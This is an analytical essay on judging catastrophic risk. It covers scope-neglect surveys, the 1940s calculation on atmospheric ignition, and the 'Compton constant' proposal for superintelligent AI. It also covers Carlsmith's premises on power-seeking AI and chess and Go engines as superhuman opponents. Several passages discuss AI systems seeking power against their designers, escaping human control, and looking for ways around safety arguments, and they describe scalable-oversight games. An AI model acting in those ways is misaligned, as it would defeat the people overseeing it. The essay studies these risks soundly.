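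Epidemiologists in 2020 also knew why the virus was spreading exponentially and what would eventually stop it. Each infected person infects several others until too few remain who can catch the disease. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of why AI time horizons keep doubling, or of where the ceiling is. The debate in *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, an online post, is partly about this. One side says that a model of growth is inadequate if it leaves out how the growth ends, and the other says that an exponential can still predict well over a limited period. Both can be right, but for the risk from AI, whether progress will level off matters less than whether it does so before systems can outwit the people in charge of them, and we can't tell that from the early part of a curve.

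The New York Times essay argues that AI forecasts have done well in fields with clear rules, such as programming and mathematics, and badly elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, warned about a decade ago that it would end radiology as a profession, yet the United States now has more radiologists than ever. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and writer on AI, suggested that it could bring economic growth of 30% this decade, while the American economy is growing by less than 2% a year. Hinton's forecast looks wrong, but Aschenbrenner's still has several years to run, and the essay acknowledges that the effects may just be late. It attributes the gap to bureaucracy, materials and politics, which slow things down however clever the machines are. If so, they might slow down a disaster as well as a boom. That would be less comforting if the disaster came through software, where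 the essay finds that progress has kept up with the forecasts.

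## Survey experiments on human extinction: does concern follow the size of the loss?

Participants in Wagenaar's experiments had to work out how large a number would become. Researchers who study scope neglect instead tell people how large a harm is and test whether their concern grows in proportion to the harm. The best-known study involves wild birds and an oil company.

In the spring of 1991, 1,205 shoppers in two malls near Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, but oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each shopper stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, report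 average answers of $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups.

Exxon paid for the research. Its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the authorities seemed likely to use a similar survey to put a price on the damage. The company stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable, although William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected this one to pass the test. His best-known critic, the economist Richard Carson, had worked for the other side, on a survey that the state of Alaska funded after the spill (Carson 2012).

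Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that the mall survey was quick, that many of the shoppers were young, and that a few very large answers distorted the averages. The questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million on the same migration route, so a shopper who thought in shares would have seen three tiny amounts. In Carson's reanalysis, which left out the highest and lowest 10% of answers, payments rose by about $8 for each extra 1% of the birds saved, from a base of about $47. The effect was probably not due to chance, but people would still pay only about 40% more to save 100 times as many birds. Carson accepts that the study is evidence of scope neglect if one trusts a quick survey in a mall.

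Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the study, raised another objection in a foreword to the 2010 edition. Each shopper saw only one of the three numbers, so they couldn't compare them the way customers in a shop can compare a small packet with a large one. Someone who has never thought about oil ponds has nothing to compare 20,000 birds with.

David Schkade and John Payne repeated the survey with 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, which did not rise consistently with the number of birds. When Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which did. He also counts more than 30 other tests that compared separate groups, and blames scope neglect on badly designed surveys rather than on how people think.

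Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of something they want, but not how much more. The second 100,000 birds may reasonably matter less to someone than the first. Economists have therefore also argued about how large the increase in payment has to be. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) defended their own survey against Desvousges and two co-authors, who thought the effect it found was too small. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with the same three critics. Even on Carson's figures, though, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average payment by about two-thirds at most. The median payment in Schkade and Payne's survey doubled, from $25 to $50, which is still small compared with the increase in birds.

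### Parfit's comparison

Human extinction would be permanent, whereas a bird population soon replaces 200,000 lost birds. The last human deaths might therefore matter far more than the ones before them. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in 1984 by asking readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought they would be wrong, because only the second war would end human history.

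Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes, and 99% with 80% to make it more plausible that the survivors would recover. In the British control group, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The experimenters then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Only 23% chose the second answer, which Schubert and colleagues describe as finding extinction uniquely bad.

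Both answers can follow from simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of people alive, and F the value of humanity's future, counted in present lives. If the survivors eventually rebuild, a catastrophe that kills 80% costs 0.8N. Killing the rest costs another 0.2N and the whole of the future. The second loss is greater when

0.2N + F > 0.8N, or F > 0.6N.

With eight billion people alive, the second loss is larger than the first only if the value of the future, F, is more than that of 4.8 billion present lives. Schubert and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, that humanity could have at least 10^16 future lives. At that number, each future life would need to count for only about a two-millionth of a present one. But for someone who gives future lives no weight, F is zero and the first loss is four times as large as the second.

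To find out why most people chose the first difference, the experimenters gave other groups different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. A fourth described a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it died out. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

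| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

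Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims, and see the death of 80% of humanity as almost as terrible as the death of everyone. When the victims are zebras, people feel the deaths less and notice the loss of the species more. The version in which people are sterilized instead of killed is weaker evidence, since its effect in the American sample could have been due to chance.

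The reminder's effect shows that many people had not been thinking about the future at all. The experimenters may also have hinted at the answer they wanted by telling participants what to consider. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and most of the American group chose the first difference. The description of a very good future had a larger effect, but it gave participants new information as well as a reminder. In a separate survey, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one thought extinction was worse.

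People who scored higher on a test of whether they resist the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that people might come round to Parfit's view if they thought about it longer, but they call this only a possibility. High scorers may differ from others in many ways, and philosophers who have thought about the question for decades still disagree.

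### How likely would extinction have to be?

Parfit's comparison leaves out probability, but governments have to weigh catastrophes that may never happen against problems that already exist. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys and two experiments on how people weigh the two, carried out between July 2022 and March 2024.

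The first survey asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to die out in the next 100 years, and their median answer was 5%. A second survey, of 251 Americans, found the same median. The median among 143 people in China was 15%, though the difference from the first American survey could be due to chance. These estimates are high, and the American ones are close to the median of 6% among extinction-risk experts in a forecasting tournament. Participants nevertheless said that extinction would have to be far more likely before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society, with a median threshold of 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

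Some of the answers contradict each other. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% set the threshold for giving it that priority above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it should not be the highest priority now. At least a third of the participants must therefore have given both answers. It is easy to agree that preventing extinction comes first when the question mentions no other use for the money.

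In the second American survey, people ranked extinction alongside seven other issues. It came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than those of any other issue, and more than they would have if everyone had placed it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

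In the first experiment, 1,000 Americans considered a risk that would kill everyone in the world and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. To make the size of the loss more vivid, half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for the world from 20% to 9.5%.

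A threshold of 9.5% is still very high if the number of deaths is what counts. Expected-value reasoning means multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so by this method someone who would give top priority to a 10% chance of losing the city should do the same for a chance of about one in 80,000 of losing the world.

The experimenters also asked participants how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five ordinary issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the question about the city and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The question about the city had halved the probability of extinction at which people said preventing it should be the top priority, but it barely affected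 how they wanted to divide resources.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning. They learned, for instance, why it can be worth preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption that would kill thousands. Most did well on the practice problems, and the experimenters told them to use the method in the rest of the survey. Their median threshold was 20%, compared with 22% in the untrained group, and the two groups' priorities were practically identical.

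The training did lower estimates of the risk of extinction. The median was 12% in the untrained group and 5% in the trained group. As a result, more of the trained participants thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority, the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted. The training may have made people more careful about probabilities, or its examples of unlikely disasters may have made small numbers seem more natural. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell which group's estimates were better. But if people had already had a settled opinion, 15 minutes of training with no new facts about extinction should not have more than halved the median estimate.

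Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities, unlike probabilities, may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale, the control group in the first experiment averaged 0.54 and the untrained group in the second averaged −0.68. That gap is far larger than the effect of either the training or the city. The order of the questions may explain it. In the first experiment, participants had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, and they set their priorities before estimating the probability of extinction. In the second, participants estimated the probability first.

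### Headlines about AI

These studies concerned extinction from any cause. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) looked at AI in particular. Some critics of AI companies say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

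People who had read about existential threats thought AI more capable of causing them. The increase was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments, though it was less certain when people used a ten-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In one experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next, larger experiment did not reproduce this. Participants answered straight after reading, so the results do not show what years of such coverage would do, or whether it affects what journalists and politicians spend their time on.

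In every group, participants thought that AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe, which is reasonable, since some of those harms have already happened. More surprisingly, they gave the two kinds of harm about the same rating for impact if they occurred. The rating scale may explain this, because it stopped at ten. Someone who had already given job losses an eight had little room left to show how much worse extinction would be. Taken literally, the ratings would mean that participants considered human extinction about as significant as misinformation, which would be extreme scope neglect.

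These experiments show little about how people would judge a superhuman opponent. Schubert and colleagues told participants how many people would die, and Coleman and colleagues named advanced AI only as one possible cause among several, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Neither study asked participants whether a more capable system could defeat people who were trying to stop it, the question on which intuition has the least experience to draw on. Hoes and Gilardi did ask what AI could cause, but ratings given after a few headlines reveal little about how people imagine such a contest. Most of the surveys are also old for this subject, and the latest dates from June 2024.

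### Are people making a mistake?

Suppose three people all rank healthcare above preventing extinction. Anna thinks extinction is practically impossible, and may have the probability wrong. Ben thinks it could happen but underestimates the loss, picturing a disaster about as bad as a large war. Clara understands what extinction would mean, but her ethical view is that morality concerns only people who already exist. If a survey asks only for their priorities, all three will give the same answer, and researchers won't be able to determine the reason behind each one.

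Few participants seem to have been like Anna. About three-quarters of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed put the risk at 1% or more. Their estimates may still be far too high or far too low, and the effect of the training suggests that many were guesses made on the spot.

Some respondents were probably like Ben. A reminder to consider humanity's future should not change the answer of someone who has already considered it and decided that it doesn't matter. But in Britain, the reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The city experiment supports the same conclusion, because the world's population is widely known, yet a comparison with a smaller number halved the threshold.

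Clara would answer Parfit's comparison consistently, and no reminder should change her answers. She would say that the first 80% of deaths are worse than the last 20% because there are four times as many. She would say the same about sterility, since four times as many living people would lose the chance to have children. Some people who resisted the reminder may share her view, but it does not seem to be the most common one. When Coleman and colleagues offered a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, people most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Only the last is purely about people alive at the time.

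Clara's ethics alone would not justify giving extinction a low priority either. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even if future generations count for nothing. She would need another reason to rank extinction below law and order. She might think that governments know how to improve policing but not how to prevent extinction, or that people suffering now have a stronger claim than people who may be in danger later. In the surveys, 92% of one American group believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how much people thought it would achieve. They also acknowledge that people may not really believe the numbers they give. A person who says 5% because they have to give a percentage, and then ranks extinction below homelessness, may be neglecting the size of the loss or may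 not believe the 5%.

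## The first atomic test: calculating a catastrophe that nobody could judge from experience

Survey respondents who put the chance of extinction at 5% had no way to calculate that number. In 1942, a few physicists in Berkeley, California, thought of a way humanity might end, and they had a theory they could use to work out whether it would happen.

The physicists were discussing how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the bomb's heat to ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If that energy set off fusion in the neighbouring air, the reaction might spread around the planet.

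The physicists disagreed at first about whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, published a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did a calculation and found ignition incredibly unlikely. Enrico Fermi never believed it would happen, but jokingly took bets on it before the first test. The physicists misjudged deuterium, which they thought in 1942 might ignite easily but later found very difficult to ignite.

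The test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945 and did not ignite the air. Bethe said he had been completely certain it would not. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

### Comparing gains with losses

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after Trinity. They asked whether very hot air would lose heat faster than nitrogen fusion supplied it, and so go out like a damp log. The hot nuclei would pass some of their energy to electrons, which would give it off as X-rays, and X-rays escape easily from a small region of hot air.

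They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. If this factor is above one, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Since they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, they made choices that favored ignition. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that every reaction released as much energy as the most dangerous one, and that all this energy stayed in the hot air until the electrons radiated it away.

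Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. Bethe estimated that the air around an atomic bomb would be at about a million degrees. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature, and X-rays escaping from so large a volume would take additional energy from the electrons.

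Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

Later work supported them. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a new calculation in a 1975 letter (*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*). His staff assumed nitrogen was five times as reactive as the size of its nuclei suggests and simulated an explosion equivalent to 375 million tons of TNT. In the simulation, the reactions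 stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

Bethe (1946) used the stars as a separate check, noting that they contain the same elements as air and water, at about 20 million degrees, and that the relevant reactions there take millions of years. He admitted that physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, so he treated this as supporting evidence. He also answered the complaint that the calculation stretched nuclear physics too far. He wrote that new phenomena were certain to appear at higher energies than laboratories had reached, but that a bomb would give nitrogen nuclei less energy than physicists normally used in experiments.

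### Three in a million

LA-602 gives no probability of ignition. The famous figure of about three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth were higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later writers have often treated his limit as the risk itself, and some have changed it to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

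Bethe rejected the whole story, writing in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. In the 1991 interview he said Compton had not seen the calculations. Compton may still have told Buck that he had a limit in mind, since a person can decide how much risk to accept without knowing the actual risk. But her article, published 14 years after the test, is poor evidence that anyone had calculated a probability.

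### Castle Bravo

Nuclear physicists could also be badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15, about two and a half times the middle of that range (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

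The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but the fastest neutrons broke it apart too and made much more tritium. Five weeks later, Koon, another bomb in the same series, produced 0.11 megatons when its designers expected about one, so their models were unreliable in both directions.

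Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had an easier task than Bravo's designers. They needed to show only that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could exaggerate the gains, whereas Bravo's designers needed to predict the actual yield. Exaggeration protects a calculation against a wrong value for something it includes, but not against something it leaves out. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 did not consider how a bomb's neutrons would turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the atmosphere. This omission had no bearing on ignition. An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, though no bomb could make the air hot enough for the factor to fall that low.

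### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord and his co-authors give a formula for this problem. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The actual risk also includes the second term, which accounts for model uncertainty, the chance that the report is mistaken.

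Suppose a report calculates the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

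A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers were checked as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time. One safety argument for a particle accelerator took about 30 steps to reach an estimated risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

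The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. When Bethe called ignition impossible, he was saying that P(X | A) is zero, which doesn't change the second term. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Physicists can get such a number from a theory, but they can't be that sure they have applied the theory correctly.

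This calculation is open to objection because both added numbers are guesses. If the risk given a flawed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example is only about two in a billion, and the thousandfold increase almost disappears even though the report hasn't changed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the risk given a flawed argument should be for a particle accelerator. But ignoring the second term means setting it to zero, which is a less plausible guess.

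The formula is therefore more useful as a reason to look for more evidence than as a way to calculate an exact risk. A second, independent argument helps because both are less likely to be wrong than either one alone. By 1975, the case against atmospheric ignition included measurements of nitrogen fusion, a new calculation, evidence from stars and a 50-megaton Soviet test, so critics would have needed to find mistakes in several places.

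### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI safety, called for AI companies to do a similar calculation before releasing a superintelligent system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he wanted them to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of the system. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems, and hoped that agreement among several of them would create the political will for global safety rules. He had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

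In a paper on the subject, Tegmark and three of his students measured how often weaker AI models could keep stronger ones in check in several games, including a debate, and modelled a chain in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. The games provide real data, but the result applies to superintelligence only if winning them is a good measure of control and the pattern continues far beyond the models tested. Bethe had the advantage of extrapolating to energies below those tested in experiments.

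Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already objected to such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a reliable probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use for asteroids. An AI catastrophe has neither, so they regard an estimate of its probability as a feeling expressed as a number. Expert estimates vary enormously, which is consistent with this view.

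*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of objection with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Officials often have to rely on imprecise and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to listen to rough warnings, but they are still judgements rather than calculations. The Challenger engineers also had evidence from earlier flights, which had damaged the seals they were worried about.

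Model uncertainty affects high estimates as well as low ones. Suppose Tegmark says 90% and a company says 0.1%, each argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed. The formula then gives 50% for Tegmark and about 5% for the company. Both estimates move towards 10%, which is itself a guess. For AI, where serious people defend estimates this far apart, doubt about the arguments is not a reason to raise every estimate.

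A calculation like LA-602 for AI would need a theory of what determines whether people keep control. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew from nuclear physics which two quantities to compare, and the size of a nitrogen nucleus gave them a sensible high value for its chance of reacting. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they train it with more computing power, but they can't infer from this what the model will try to do or what it could persuade a person to do. Persuasion and hacking have no known upper limit comparable to the size of a nucleus. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system trying to escape control might also look for ways around a safety argument.

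### Splitting the judgement into smaller ones

Without such a theory, people can still divide the question into parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
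| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the latter seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

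The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting the question makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who put the total risk at 1% and 40% may agree about which systems companies will build and differ only about how hard it is to make them safe. They can then look for evidence on that point. Splitting also keeps people from answering the whole question with a single feeling about AI, although that feeling can still influence all six numbers.

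Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If someone gives six premises a probability of 90% each, the product is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%. The person who chose 80% may feel only slightly more cautious, but their estimate is about half as large. Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher.

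Carlsmith is right to use conditional probabilities, but they are hard to estimate. To judge whether humanity would lose power permanently, he has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world might be much more alert, or they might already be losing power. An estimate based on today's world could therefore be too high or too low.

Splitting can also make the final estimate too high. A series of premises reads like a story, and people tend to find detailed stories more believable than they should, as in the conjunction fallacy. But the product leaves out catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises, such as people deliberately using AI to kill on a huge scale, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

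LA-602 also split its problem into parts, and physicists could measure one of them, how readily nitrogen fuses, by building an accelerator. It will become clear over time whether companies can build the systems Carlsmith describes, and experiments on weaker models may show how hard it is to stop them seeking power. But nobody has a safe way to measure whether humanity could stop a superintelligent system that was already trying to take control.

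## Chess and Go engines: what a large gap in ability looks like to the weaker side

Programs overtook the best human chess players in the 2000s and the best Go players in about 2017. Losing to them does no harm, so people can play them as often as they like and record the results. People therefore have more measured experience of superhuman opponents in board games than in any other field.

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game is

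E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Two equal players expect half a point each. If A's rating is 800 points lower than B's, the exponent is 2, so E = 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. Over 100 games A can expect about one point, perhaps by drawing two and losing the rest.

The formula can also be used to calculate a rating gap from a score. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that the grandmaster scored 4 points out of a possible 44 against an early version of the engine. That is one point in 11, which corresponds to a rating gap of exactly 400 points.

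Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger and amateur player titotal, gives the engine Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. Under the rating formula, the highest-rated human in history would expect about 2% of the points against Stockfish, and titotal, who is rated about 1100, would have a one in 1.3 million chance of winning. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal thinks the true chance is even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

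### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him nobody could write such a story. An author can say a character is far cleverer than the author, but can't work out what the character would do.

In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Weaker players couldn't always predict its next move, because anyone who could would have been able to play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Yet it was easy to predict that Deep Blue would beat an amateur. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being able to predict that a more capable agent will reach its goal, but not how.

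Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, but the same move from Deep Blue should worry you, because it has probably found something you missed. You expect Deep Blue to win because you know it chooses its moves to win, and your probabilities for individual moves don't include that knowledge.

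A large gap in ability limits how much the weaker player can learn from trying to imagine a defeat. Suppose a club player has a 99% chance of losing to an engine, and before each game she tries to work out how she will lose. She foresees the loss in only 1 of every 100 games she loses, and never foresees one in the games she doesn't lose. By Bayes's theorem, failing to think of a way to lose should lower her estimate of her chance of losing from 99% to about 98.99%. She would learn more from the exercise against another club player, because she can often see what an equal is planning.

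The lack of a convincing description of how software could defeat humanity is weak evidence that AI is safe, although some people doubt the danger for that reason. People would probably have trouble describing how a far more capable system could defeat them, whether or not a way existed.

It is not evidence of danger either. The club player expects to lose because the engine has earned its rating in thousands of games. A superintelligent system would have no such record against humanity. Anyone who predicts that it would win must argue separately that it would want something people would resist, that its superiority would extend to the kind of contest that followed, and that there would be a way to win. Some games offer no way to beat a careful player. A careful child, for example, can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. Arbital acknowledges that the reasoning does not hold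 in simple, closed domains like this, where people may already know the best play.

### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. DeepMind announced the result the following January, along with an upcoming match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee studied the games against Fan and concluded that the program was not yet at his level. He predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, and most professionals who had reviewed the games also expected him to win. The day before the match, after hearing how AlphaGo chose its moves, Lee said he might not win 5–0.

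AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Under the Elo formula, winning 80% of games corresponds to a rating gap of about 240 points, though five games are too few to measure the gap well.

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where professionals would rarely play so early. One of the English-language commentators, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. The stone later turned out to be well placed, and the move is now one of the most famous in Go. The commentators had at first judged it as they might a strange move by a weak player, although AlphaGo had beaten Lee the day before.

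Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own, move 78. AlphaGo had given that move a very low probability, and it answered badly and never recovered. A stronger player is usually better at foreseeing an opponent's moves, but it still misses some.

Go gives players the regular environment and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, and Lee had been a professional since he was 12. He may have judged the games against Fan correctly. But the program had trained for five more months by the time he played it in March, and his experience of human players, who improve slowly at that level, gave him no idea how much it would improve. By January 2017 a newer version had won 60 online games in a row against professionals. Lee called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated" when he retired in 2019.

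### How long programs took to pass people

Yudkowsky has argued that people exaggerate the differences in intelligence between humans. A village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale that starts with a mouse and passes through a chimpanzee. If so, a machine that improved steadily along this scale would spend a long time below human level and then pass through the human range very quickly, leaving people little time to get used to it.

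In his essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he found this argument very convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts. Her project estimated how long programs took to go from human beginner to superhuman level at several games. The table combines its figures for chess with those in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (both 2020).

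| Game | First attempt to human beginner | Beginner to superhuman | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | about 11 years, up to 2020 |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | more than 30 years | 3 years, up to 2020 |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |

Chess programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took half a century to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. This is nearly the reverse of what the argument predicts. Programs improved faster at other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about 20 years for the computer game StarCraft. In recognizing objects in photographs, programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

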